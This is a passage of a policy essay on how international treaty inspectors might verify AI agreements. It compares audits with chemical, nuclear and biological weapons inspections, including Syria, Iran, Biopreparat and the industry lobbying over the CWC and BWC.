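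In May 2026, a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites, along with thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Syria*. In June, the Syrian government added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions to the declaration it had inherited. The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) regards this as confirming the inspectors' earlier assessment. Russia, Assad's former ally, questioned how quickly the OPCW appeared to be assigning blame.

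DW reported that the OPCW's council restored Syria's rights by consensus in July. SNHR notes that Syria had not fully met the condition set in 2021, since 19 of the 26 issues remained open. In August, inspectors watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction on Syrian territory since 2014. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) reports that in early November a team identified more equipment probably involved in making or using chemical weapons. Land mines and missing records still slow the work.

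The staff deserve credit for refusing to call the declaration complete, and their doubts proved right. But they needed former insiders, government documents and, above all, a change of government to find the hidden weapons.

#### Iran

Outsiders started the dispute over Iran's undeclared nuclear work. In 2002, an exiled opposition group publicly identified nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. Inspectors visited the next year and found particles of highly enriched uranium that Iran had to explain. After Israeli agents took a large archive of nuclear documents from Tehran in 2018, inspectors found traces of uranium at several places Iran had never declared. Inspectors used intelligence to decide where to look and took environmental samples to get evidence they could judge for themselves.

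Before June 2025, inspectors were at Iran's declared facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Israel and the United States then bombed several of those facilities. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran has since kept them out of every facility except the Bushehr power plant. A second war began in February 2026 and damaged more sites.

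As a result, the IAEA can no longer account even for material it used to check. In a report dated November 13, 2026, the agency said that it could not verify the location or state of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. At 60% enrichment, this contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's significant quantity. The agency aims to detect the diversion of such material within a month, but it had not seen this stock for 17 months.

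Iran also has an enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that no inspector has ever entered. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Iran told the agency about the plant on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day, and they still do not know exactly where the plant is.

The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026), Iran's deputy foreign minister says inspectors will not see the damaged sites until the war has ended permanently and Iran's conditions are met. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director, says he cannot confirm that Iran's nuclear programme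 is peaceful. A month earlier, he said there were no signs of Iran rebuilding the sites, presumably based on satellite images.

Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the strikes. Whether or not that is true, military action has twice followed IAEA findings, so other governments may hesitate to show inspectors where their valuable equipment is. The US State Department has made this worse by offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which Iran says could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi has promised to protect confidential information, but he cannot control what governments do with the findings he must report to them.

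### Who inspects, and who has to accuse

Three famous disputes are too small a sample to show what treaties normally provide for. In June 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues published an analysis of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties dating from 1959 to 2015. They used a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre.

In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other in 95% of cases, and a new or existing institution carries out inspections in only 4.9%. In treaties with more members, the institutional share rises to 47.4%. Mutual visits are harder to organise among a hundred governments than between two, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

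A neutral body may be fairer to the host than a rival government, but it lacks the rival's satellites and spies. The IAEA, for example, has to wait for others to share intelligence. The treaties reflect this difference. All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with national technical means, and all seven that ban concealing things from them, appear in bilateral treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend that an AI treaty with many members also protect this kind of monitoring, which would be new.

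Institutional inspectors partly compensate by using remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that report automatically, at eight or nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. For AI, this could mean installing meters and tamper-resistant logs at declared data centres, which inspectors would visit when something looked wrong.

These figures describe what treaties allow, whether or not governments do it. A right that nobody has used in 29 years can count as a mechanism, just as a daily inspection can. The analysis came out of a two-day workshop in April 2026, so its finer percentages deserve some caution, but the gap between bilateral and multilateral treaties is too large for small errors to explain.

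The analysis's most original proposal is meant to fix the disuse of challenge inspections. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud services, and an anomaly in computing use would automatically trigger an inspection. No government would have to accuse another, so a suspect's powerful allies would have no accuser to pressure.

How often innocent companies were inspected would depend on the threshold the treaty set for triggering an inspection. If the network checked 1,000 data centres every month and raised a false alarm in 0.5% of checks, it would trigger 60 unnecessary inspections a year. An inspectorate the size of the OPCW's, with about 100 inspectors, could probably manage that, and an inspection would carry little shame because so many innocent companies would receive one. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, there would be 600 unnecessary inspections a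 year, and governments would soon ask for a higher threshold.

Automatic triggers would work best at sites the network already measures. A hidden data centre with its own generators and smuggled chips might produce no anomaly, so the treaty could add a fixed number of visits each year to places chosen at random from a list of large electricity users, declared or not. These visits, like the random backchecks in Gujarat, would not require suspicion. But neither the triggers nor the random visits could force a government to admit the inspectors. North Korea, for example, refused a special inspection that the IAEA had requested on its own authority.

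### What an AI firm would probably meet

If an AI agreement followed the usual pattern of treaty verification, a hyperscaler might receive dozens of routine visits to declared data centres over ten years and no challenge inspection. Its compliance staff would prepare records, brief the inspectors, escort them and comment on a draft report. Critics of the comparison with audits rightly say that an inspector may distrust the company more than an auditor does, but they can exaggerate how unfamiliar the visits would feel.

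Audits prepare a company well for routine visits partly because inspectors on those visits check little beyond what the company has declared. Under an agreement that relied on routine visits alone, inspectors could miss a hidden data centre, as the IAEA missed Iraq's programme. The critics would then be right about the result, even though they had misjudged the inspections.

When a host blocks routine inspectors, they can still refuse to give a conclusion, as the OPCW did for years in Syria and the IAEA is doing now in Iran. Financial auditors similarly issue a disclaimer of opinion when they can't get enough evidence. Investors can respond to a disclaimer by selling their shares, but governments have to agree on a response when inspectors refuse to give a conclusion. An AI treaty could settle some of that response in advance, for example by halting chip exports to a country whenever inspectors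 had gone three months without access.

AI firms would need to prepare separately for the rare challenge inspection. The OPCW trains its inspectors for it with exercises, including one in Slovakia in May 2025 in which 13 inspectors practised with live chemical agents. Inspectors normally serve for no more than seven years, and none who has finished a term has carried out a real challenge inspection. A data-centre company could also rehearse by having outsiders arrive at an undeclared site with 12 hours' notice. Its SOC 2 files would help with the escorts and the paperwork, but someone would have to decide within four hours whether to let the team in.

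## Whether the firm or its government would be doing the deceiving

If a US chemical company refuses to admit international inspectors for a routine visit, its own government can overrule it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge may consent to the inspection, and by consenting affirms that they have the authority to do so. If nobody consents, BIS seeks an administrative warrant, which a court can grant without evidence of a crime. By then the government has received the OPCW's notice and is preparing the host team that will escort the inspectors.

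A company has more power over an audit than over a treaty inspection. It can end the contract, hire a different auditor or stop buying SOC 2 reports, and it usually risks nothing worse than losing customers. Under a treaty, the government can stop an inspection. The US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that he decides may threaten national security, and the inspectors cannot get a warrant against him.

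A treaty binds states, while an audit concerns a firm, so the value of a firm's audit history depends on who is lying. The firm may be deceiving both its government and the inspectors, the government may be hiding something the firm doesn't know about, or the two may be hiding something together.

| Evidence | The firm deceives its government | The government deceives the firm | They deceive the inspectors together |
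|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's inventory and logs | Suspect, but the government can seize the originals | Honest, but missing whatever the firm does not know | Suspect |
| The auditor's files | Useful, because the firm does not control them | Honest, with the same gaps | Weak if the auditor works under the same government |
| Customs and electricity data | Useful | Suspect | Suspect |
| Foreign suppliers' sales records | Useful | Useful | Useful, unless the buyer used a front company |
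| Interviews with staff | Useful if some of them know | May reveal small inconsistencies | Depends on how many know and whether they can talk safely |

### A firm that deceives its own government

Suppose a developer has promised to stay below a training limit but secretly trains a larger model on rented chips. Its government has signed the treaty and wants to comply with it. The government can search the developer's offices, demand bank records and question employees under oath, all of which helps the inspectors.

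Audit records are most useful when the firm is the one deceiving inspectors. If an auditor copied the company's chip inventory in March, the company can't quietly rewrite it in September. Audit experience is less clearly an advantage, because it teaches honest employees where to find the records but also teaches managers who want to deceive inspectors which records auditors usually request and how they choose samples.

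If inspectors find the secret project first, other governments will suspect that the host government knew. Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to help tell whether the host government was involved. It should normally notice violations on its own territory before an international inspector does, so its failure to report one could be a sign that it was.

A government's failure to report a violation would be a fairly weak sign that it was complicit. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fifth of corporate violations have government backing, and that honest governments report 70% of the violations on their territory before inspectors find them, while complicit governments report 5%. If a government has reported nothing, the chance that it was complicit rises from 20% to about 44%. An honest government with a slow regulator could therefore easily look guilty. A dishonest government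 could also report one company's minor violation to make its silence about a larger one more believable.

### A government that deceives the firm

An intelligence agency could rent computing power through a front company, or buy chips that a cloud provider was retiring. The provider would then give inspectors a wrong declaration, even though its managers could truthfully sign a statement that it was accurate to the best of their knowledge.

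The firm's records could still expose its government. Suppose a provider sells 5,000 old chips to a recycler that secretly works for the agency, and accurately records the sale. An inspector who traced the chips to the recycler and asked for proof that they were destroyed might discover that they were still running. The provider's audit experience would help only by making the records easier to find, because its staff would know of no secret to hide or reveal.

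The greater risk is that the government alters the evidence before it reaches the inspectors. US chemical companies send their declarations to their own government, and an AI treaty might work the same way. One remedy is a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from a set of data. Anyone who holds the string can later check that the data has not changed, but cannot read the data from it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes using commitments to check what AI chips have computed. A company could do the same for its inventory, sending the string directly to the inspectors each month.

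### A firm and a government that hide something together

If the host government is part of the deception, it can use its inspection duties to help the violator. The officials who receive the notice can warn the site. The escorts can steer inspectors away from a room, and the leader of the host team can call a request unreasonable. Nobody will seek a warrant, because only the government could ask for one.

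Domestic audits offer little protection when the government is behind the deception, because it can threaten an auditor's licence or use secrecy laws to keep the auditor quiet. The company's audit experience may even help the deception, since its staff are used to giving clear briefings and producing tidy documents. Records in other countries remain more reliable because the government can't easily change them.

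### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union carried out this kind of joint deception for years. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate. Soon afterwards it created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for vaccines and other medical products. Its institutes did some civilian work but also developed weapons for the Ministry of Defence. One at Obolensk studied bacteria, one called Vector in western Siberia studied viruses, and one in Leningrad worked on peptides and how to formulate biological agents. The military also had its own laboratories.

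In 1979, 68 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western experts suspected a laboratory leak, and The Guardian (2001) notes that they were later proved right. But Christopher Davis, a former British defence intelligence officer, recalls in PBS Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that such worries met with a lot of scepticism in the 1980s.

In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of the Leningrad institute, defected to Britain. British officials were at first cautious about his account because the West knew little about him. In January 1991, British and American specialists visited four Biopreparat sites. One of the Americans told PBS that the team wanted to see what was in the buildings and judge the programme's intent on the spot.

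The hosts presented the institutes as centres for medicine and agriculture. David Kelly, a British member of the team, later described how officials at Obolensk cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. The officials also argued with the visitors over access to a chamber for testing explosive aerosols. At Vector, technical staff said they were working on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them.

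The visitors concluded that the institutes had been developing weapons, because much of the equipment made little sense for vaccines. But they found no weapon, and the Soviet government continued to deny the programme.

Kanatjan Alibekov, one of Biopreparat's most senior scientists, reached the United States in 1992 and confirmed what Pasechnik had said. In *Biohazard*, a memoir he later wrote under the name Ken Alibek, he recounts how he helped prepare the institutes for the visitors and describes industrial-scale weapons production that they had not seen.

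Part of the Russian state may have deceived its own president as well as foreign governments. President Boris Yeltsin ordered the programme to close in April 1992, but Newsweek's *Planning a Plague* reported a senior defector's claim that offensive work had continued within Biopreparat after the order. Most of what the public knows comes from people in the civilian institutes. The military officers who ran the programme have either kept quiet or denied it.

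The 1991 visits were useful even though the hosts were lying, because the visitors could recognise equipment that did not fit their hosts' story. Inspectors at a data centre would have fewer such clues. A forbidden training run uses the same chips, racks and cooling as a permitted one, so inspectors would need logs or measurements to tell them apart.

### The opponent that AI researchers plan for

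The main papers on verifying AI agreements assume a deception close to Biopreparat's. Baker and colleagues plan for a government that enlists chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users in the same deception. Inspectors then can't rely on a cloud provider to report a customer, or on a chip designer to guarantee its own security features. Such collusion also removes most of the reasons for trusting a commercial audit.

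*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects states to spend billions of dollars on AI projects, and perhaps billions more on evading verification. It therefore aims to make violations much harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take over 100 times as long, so that a 29-day run would take about eight years. The paper also warns against assuming that states could use only the methods that companies now choose to save money. An auditor who knows how AI companies normally operate could easily make that mistake.

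Harack and colleagues describe a slightly more cautious opponent. They borrow the idea of a "covert adversary" from cryptography, meaning someone who follows the rules only when breaking them would risk getting caught. They also make four deliberately pessimistic assumptions:

- **Scattered training.** Developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors will have to monitor small data centres too.
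- **Rapid progress in algorithms.** A given number of chips may soon be able to produce much more capable models.
- **Secret users.** Militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work.
- **Rules for secret work.** Treaties may have to regulate even that work in detail, so verification must protect state secrets.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that a system designed to detect cheating by a hostile state should also work in easier conditions. This makes sense for a treaty between rivals, but governments may wait years for such a system when a simpler one could already catch a dishonest company. The paper also recommends separate research on domestic regulation and less capable opponents.

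As with the proposals for finding hidden data centres, some of these papers share authors, so they are not independent. Aaron Scher worked on *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and the Oxford report. Miles Brundage also worked on the Oxford report and has worked with Baker.

The draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, accounts for both honest and dishonest governments. Domestic police and intelligence agencies would help locate chips, which works only if their governments want to find them. The draft also supports independent checks by the United States and China on each other, so that neither has to trust the other's police.

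### Military and classified computing

A government might not need to hide a forbidden project if it could call the project military and refuse to discuss it. Some hyperscalers already do secret work. AWS, for example, runs separate cloud regions for secret and top-secret US government data. A commercial customer's SOC 2 report would not normally cover those regions.

Existing inspection rules allow such secrets. When a US chemical company consents to a routine inspection, its consent does not cover information that the government controls under its arms-export rules. A similar exception in an AI treaty could be large enough to hide a violation. Suppose a country has a million chips and exempts 3% of them as military. At the speed and utilisation used in the earlier examples, those 30,000 chips could perform 10^25 operations in about ten days.

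Harack and colleagues treat this as a conflict between transparency and security. Inspectors want to know where every chip is, but a military that depends on its chips will not want a rival to know where to strike. Baker and colleagues are less worried about revealing locations, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But each of those countries could retaliate against an attack. A country that could not retaliate may give more weight to the example of Iran, whose inspected nuclear sites were attacked in 2025.

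The Oxford report suggests two ways to reduce the conflict. A military could put its chips in sealed containers with monitoring equipment inside, then move them to undisclosed locations. Inspectors would see evidence of how the chips were being used without learning where they were. The two sides could also build and guard a neutral data centre together. Secret computations would be checked there against earlier cryptographic commitments, and inspectors would learn only whether the computations followed the rules.

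Neither idea is ready for large-scale use. Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect verification to remain limited even then. In the meantime, they advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive military equipment, so that future inspectors can visit the facilities without seeing the equipment.

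### Whether a commercial firm could keep the secret

One reply is that a large company would make a poor partner in concealment because too many people would know. Baker and colleagues list AI researchers, construction workers, maintenance and security staff, lawyers, and people in finance and purchasing among the employees who might notice an undeclared data centre. Employees of chip and energy suppliers might notice too.

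Developers' published lists of contributors already run to hundreds of names and probably leave out many of these people. Tampering with the chips would involve still more people. A hardware specialist told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design normally requires several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail.

Customers and foreign suppliers make secrecy even harder. If a cloud provider diverted 10,000 chips to a secret project, it would have to turn away customers or buy replacements. Its suppliers abroad would have their own records of the purchases, and foreign customers might leave if they suspected the provider was helping its government cheat.

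A government might respond by dividing the work so that few people understand it. Baker and colleagues suggest making employees' regular meetings with inspectors all the same length, so that the government can't tell who reported something. Harack and colleagues are more sceptical about evidence from personnel and would not make an agreement depend on it alone.

Biopreparat supports the sceptics. By most accounts it employed about 30,000 people, and its first senior defector, Pasechnik, reached the West after roughly 15 years. That is one such defection in about 450,000 person-years. At the same rate, a secret AI project with 200 people would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a defection in two years. But Soviet citizens could rarely travel abroad, and many Biopreparat employees did not know the purpose of their work. Engineers at an international cloud company can change jobs, leave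 the country or call a journalist.

Companies in open societies have kept government secrets too. Under PRISM, a US surveillance programme that began in 2007, large internet companies handed over customers' data in response to secret legal demands. The public learned of the programme only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a government contractor, leaked documents about it. The companies were obeying orders under US law, and their employees might have been less willing to help break a treaty. But the programme stayed secret for much longer than a training run would take.

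A government that worried about leaks would probably tell as few of the company's employees as possible about the hidden activity. It might take only the chips and a small team with security clearances, and give everyone else an innocent explanation. Most of the company would then keep honest records, which inspectors could compare with what the government had declared.

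## Whether firms used to inspection accept treaty inspectors

Companies can also limit what inspectors see by lobbying while governments are still negotiating. US chemical and drug manufacturers had both dealt with government inspectors for decades before anyone proposed international ones. The chemical industry helped design the inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention and urged the Senate to ratify it in 1997. The drug industry opposed routine visits under a proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the US government rejected the protocol in 2001. Experience of inspection is therefore not enough on its own to make companies accept treaty inspectors.

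### How the chemical industry came to support inspection

Part of the US chemical industry made poison gas in the First World War, then lobbied successfully against Senate ratification of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of such gas. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, traces the industry's change of mind to the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could seriously damage their image.

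The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose 180 members owned more than 90% of US chemical production capacity, began supporting a global ban on chemical weapons in 1978. The industry no longer made them, so a ban would cost it no sales. The association also expected better terms if it took part in the talks, and knew that opposing the ban would look bad. Senior executives from ten companies met US officials regularly. After a conference in Canberra in 1989, an international industry group also advised the negotiators in Geneva.

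In June 1991, the CMA and its foreign counterparts asked for wider inspections than the negotiators had planned. The draft focused on plants that made chemicals with both civilian and military uses, most of them in Western countries. The associations proposed random inspections of all plants capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients, as long as the procedures protected legitimate business interests. This would have made it harder to hide weapons production in an ordinary plant and put more foreign competitors under the same burden. US officials at first favoured the proposal but became concerned that it would expose sensitive military sites. The negotiators widened the regime by less than the industry wanted.

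### What the trial inspections found

The companies' main fear was industrial espionage. Years of federal and state plant inspections had not eased their fear of treaty teams, which might include citizens of rival countries. A study commissioned by the CMA found that many chemical companies anonymously obtained competitors' compliance reports from US agencies through law firms or consultants. The companies therefore knew from experience how information given to an inspector could reach a rival.

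Governments tested the inspection procedures before they finished the treaty. In February 1991, New Zealand sent a report on its trial inspection to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty. The team for the third US trial, at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, included a Monsanto engineer who did not know the site and whose task was to see what a spy could learn. He spent two and a half days looking at equipment and reading records, and learned enough about the production process to save a competitor significant time and money.

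The Office of Technology Assessment thought the trial might be a worst case, because the engineer had no inspection duties and was supervised less than his colleagues. A real spy would have to get onto the team that visited the right plant, and would probably find it easier to bribe an employee. Companies could still use the trial to plan specific precautions, such as covering an instrument panel or choosing a different route.

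Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, drew on trials in several countries. According to several of the trial reports, inspectors could protect secrets quickly and effectively only if they and the plant's staff cooperated. Britain tried random selective access at four military facilities and concluded that inspectors could work effectively even where nuclear weapons were stored. Greco thought existing health and environmental checks on chemical plants offered useful lessons about confidentiality but generally fell far short of what the treaty would need.

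The industry won much of what it asked for, including managed access and limits on the length and number of routine inspections. A company can also ask inspectors to analyse samples on site and test only for chemicals the treaty covers. The Commerce Department tried out the declaration forms and revised them after comments from companies and the CMA.

In 1993, the chemical industry's support for the Chemical Weapons Convention still depended on how governments carried out the inspections. By the time of the ratification debate, the Los Angeles Times commentary *Ratify the Chemical Weapons Treaty as a Force Against Terrorism* called that support unconditional and credited the industry's close involvement in the talks. *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (Remillard, 1997) reports a CMA leader's remark that senators always seemed surprised that the industry supported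 the treaty. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997.

The industry also had money at stake. The convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that have not joined, so US companies would have lost foreign customers if the United States had stayed out. The CMA put the possible loss at up to $600 million a year. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which opposed ratification, hinted that the association was attracted by the prospect of selling more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran.

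### What the drug industry refused

The main drug-industry association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), also wanted the Senate to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC* quotes a letter from PhRMA's president. But by 2000, PhRMA was opposing some of the visits that negotiators wanted to add to the Biological Weapons Convention.

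Drug companies had more relevant experience of inspection than a company that buys SOC 2 reports. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) check how medicines are made, and refusing them entry is an offence. A few companies had also dealt with foreign inspectors, because the British medicines agency periodically inspected US plants that made sterile drugs for sale in Britain. The agency gave one or two months' notice, charged the company for the visit and needed the company's permission to release any information.

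The draft protocol included three main measures. Countries would declare facilities that could be used for either weapons or peaceful work. Inspectors could investigate a suspected violation. They could also make non-challenge visits, which did not require anyone to have accused the host, to check declared facilities or clear up questions about a declaration.

In their joint paper, *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000), PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists disagreed about non-challenge visits. PhRMA accepted the declarations and investigations but opposed the visits because it thought they put trade secrets and companies' reputations at risk for too little benefit. The scientists considered the visits essential.

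The industry accepted investigations, the more hostile kind of inspection, and rejected the milder routine visits. An investigation would happen only if there were evidence of a violation and the treaty's council voted for it, so an honest company could expect never to have one, though it might well receive a routine visit. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it.

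PhRMA also wanted US law to give companies a large say in any inspection. Klotz and colleagues proposed that:

- a site's own managers, not government officials, should decide what inspectors could see;
- companies should help prepare declarations about their facilities and approve them before the government sent them;
- the government should seek companies' views on proposed inspectors.

In a note published with the paper, Penny Cass cites J.P. Robinson's view that a regularly inspected drug plant that met international manufacturing standards was unlikely to pose a risk, because covert production there would be difficult. This view supports relying on existing inspections, and an AI company might use its audit reports to make the same argument. The argument has some force for a plant that regulators know well, but gives no assurance about one they have never visited.

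Drug companies had less chance than chemical companies to gain confidence through trial inspections. In February 1994, Russian officials visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana under an arrangement that followed the visits to Biopreparat. The State Department handled the visit badly, which left the industry more wary of international inspectors. In 1999, Congress called for a series of trial visits and investigations, but critics later complained of a lack of them. CSIS, a Washington research centre, invited more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to draw up detailed plans for trial inspections, but its report came after the negotiations had failed.

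### Why the United States rejected the protocol

International Information Programs reported that in September 2000 a Pentagon official told Congress the protocol would be "an important and useful contribution", though it would not solve the problem of biological weapons. Ten months later, under a new president, the US government rejected it. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other governments that no change to the text could make it work. The Acronym Institute reported that many were shocked to hear him reject the whole idea of a legally binding protocol.

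Most of the reasons for rejecting the protocol in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) concern what inspectors could find. Chemical-weapons ingredients come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, but biological work that could be used for weapons might take place at thousands or tens of thousands of sites in the United States alone, and the list would keep changing. Inspectors would visit a few sites from an incomplete list, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating. Mahley also wanted to protect US biodefence research, which was more extensive than any other country's declared programme.

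He shared the drug industry's concern about secrets. A plant's total capacity could reveal the size of its market, and the arrangement of ordinary equipment could reveal how it kept its costs down. Hiding such details might not help, because competitors or hostile governments could treat the precautions as a sign of guilt.

At the *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Mahley denied that lobbying by drug companies had determined the US decision. He had a political reason to say so, but the government's own objections were substantial. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) argues that the talks would have failed even without the US decision, because some governments wanted to weaken the convention. The industry probably had an indirect influence, because the protections it won limited what inspectors could learn and made it easier for officials to say that the visits weren't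 worth the trouble.

### Five explanations for the difference

The table compares the two industries on five possible reasons for accepting or resisting inspectors. The development costs come from the Office of Technology Assessment, which calculated them slightly differently for each industry.

| Possible reason | Chemical industry | Drug industry |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with inspection | Years of federal and state inspections | FDA inspections, and British ones for a few companies |
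| Value of the secrets | A new pesticide took about 10 years and $25 million to develop | A new drug took about 12 years and $194 million |
| Trade penalties for staying outside | Restrictions on chemical sales to and from non-members | No comparable loss of sales in prospect |
| Reputation | Opposing the ban would have revived memories of Agent Orange | A visit might make an innocent company look suspect |
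| Trust in the inspectors | Companies helped design the procedures and took part in trials | The Pfizer visit had gone badly, and few trials followed |

Familiarity with inspection cannot explain why the two industries responded differently, because both had it. PhRMA's own record is stronger evidence, since its members had the same experience with the FDA when PhRMA supported one treaty as when it opposed visits under the other. Familiarity may have made both industries more willing to accept inspectors than they would otherwise have been, but testing that would require a similar industry that had never had inspectors.

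The other four reasons would all have led to the same result, so two cases can't show which mattered most. PhRMA's change of position is consistent with secrets mattering most, since the chemical treaty probably threatened few of its members' most valuable secrets. Congress noted in 1999 that a single strain of bacteria could represent a large part of a company's investment. But the chemical treaty also came with trade penalties, a better-tested procedure and more public attention.

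Foreign companies with valuable drug secrets let British inspectors into their plants because they wanted to sell in Britain. This is limited evidence that access to a market can outweigh the fear of losing secrets. The inspectors also gave long notice and kept what they learned confidential, and these terms may have mattered as much as access to the market.

What the industries wanted does not fully explain what happened to the treaties. The US government's position changed between September 2000 and July 2001, though the drug industry probably did not change much. Biology was also harder to inspect than chemistry, whatever companies thought.

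### Which industry AI companies resemble

A hyperscaler's largest data centres are more like chemical plants. They are big and recognisable, and much of their equipment comes from outside suppliers. Inspectors could count chips without learning how a customer's model works. A chip count would still reveal capacity, one of the secrets Mahley wanted to protect, and a cloud provider might not want rivals to know how much it could sell.

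An AI developer's research is closer to drug development. Model weights, like a strain of bacteria, hold the results of an expensive project in a form that someone can copy. A visitor might also learn a training method from a conversation or a whiteboard. Small computing clusters would be as hard to list as biology laboratories. Some companies both run data centres and develop models. Such a company might accept a chip count but refuse a visit to its researchers, much as PhRMA supported one treaty and opposed visits under another.

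By the time of their treaties, chemical and drug companies had no commercial interest in the weapons that governments wanted to ban, whereas an agreement that limited training runs would restrict a frontier AI developer's main business. In this respect, AI developers are closer to the chemical companies of the 1920s, which had recently made poison gas and opposed a ban on using it.

Governments could recreate some of the conditions that won over the chemical industry. They could restrict sales of AI chips to countries outside the agreement, so that a company would lose business if its government stayed out. They could also repeat the Monsanto trial inspection at a data centre. The team would include an engineer from another part of the company, whose only job would be to learn as much as possible about customers, layout and training methods. The company would have less reason to object if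 the engineer learned little, and if not, both sides would know what to cover before the first real visit.

### What AI companies have said

Some AI leaders have endorsed international inspection in general terms. OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023 that the most advanced projects would probably need something like the IAEA, with authority to inspect systems and require audits. In early 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a similar agency to monitor unsafe projects. OpenAI's Sam Altman told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate on AI.

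These statements committed the companies to very little, because no such agency exists. The CMA's support in 1978 also committed it to little, but that support became more convincing when chemical companies proposed detailed procedures and let trial inspectors into their plants. No leading AI developer is publicly known to have hosted a trial treaty inspection.

Companies have also resisted some forms of government control. In May 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be disastrous for US leadership. A company could consistently oppose such licensing and still accept inspectors, but the inspectors' findings would have little effect unless a government could act on them.

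The 2026 promises to admit embedded evaluators were more specific than these endorsements, but like the White House accord, they concerned outsiders the companies choose. A company can learn a lot from such outsiders and still refuse an inspector from a foreign government.

PhRMA wanted similar control over routine visits, but it accepted that inspectors could investigate a suspected violation if the treaty's council voted for it. The pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI include nothing equivalent. The drug industry is usually cited as a reluctant one, but on this point it had agreed to more than AI companies have so far promised in specific terms.

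A treaty negotiator could find out how far the companies would go by asking each to accept one visit in which it could not choose the inspectors or the date, and could correct errors in the report but not block it. A company that agreed to all of this would have accepted roughly what a US chemical plant accepts now. If a company objected only to the condition on the report, the dispute would probably be about secrets, and a trial run might help to settle it. If it objected to not choosing the inspectors, negotiators could offer to let it challenge particular inspectors but not appoint them.

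The EU's AI Act already bars AI companies from refusing inspection. The European Commission can evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to help, demand access and fine a company that withholds it. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. They apply to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the rules, and to Meta, which refused to sign it.

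The Commission is a regulator that checks models, whereas a treaty inspector would look for hidden data centres. Companies accept its authority because they want to sell in the market it controls, which is much the same reason American drug makers admitted British inspectors. If the Commission asked for access that a company would prefer to refuse, the company's response would show how much that market is worth to it.
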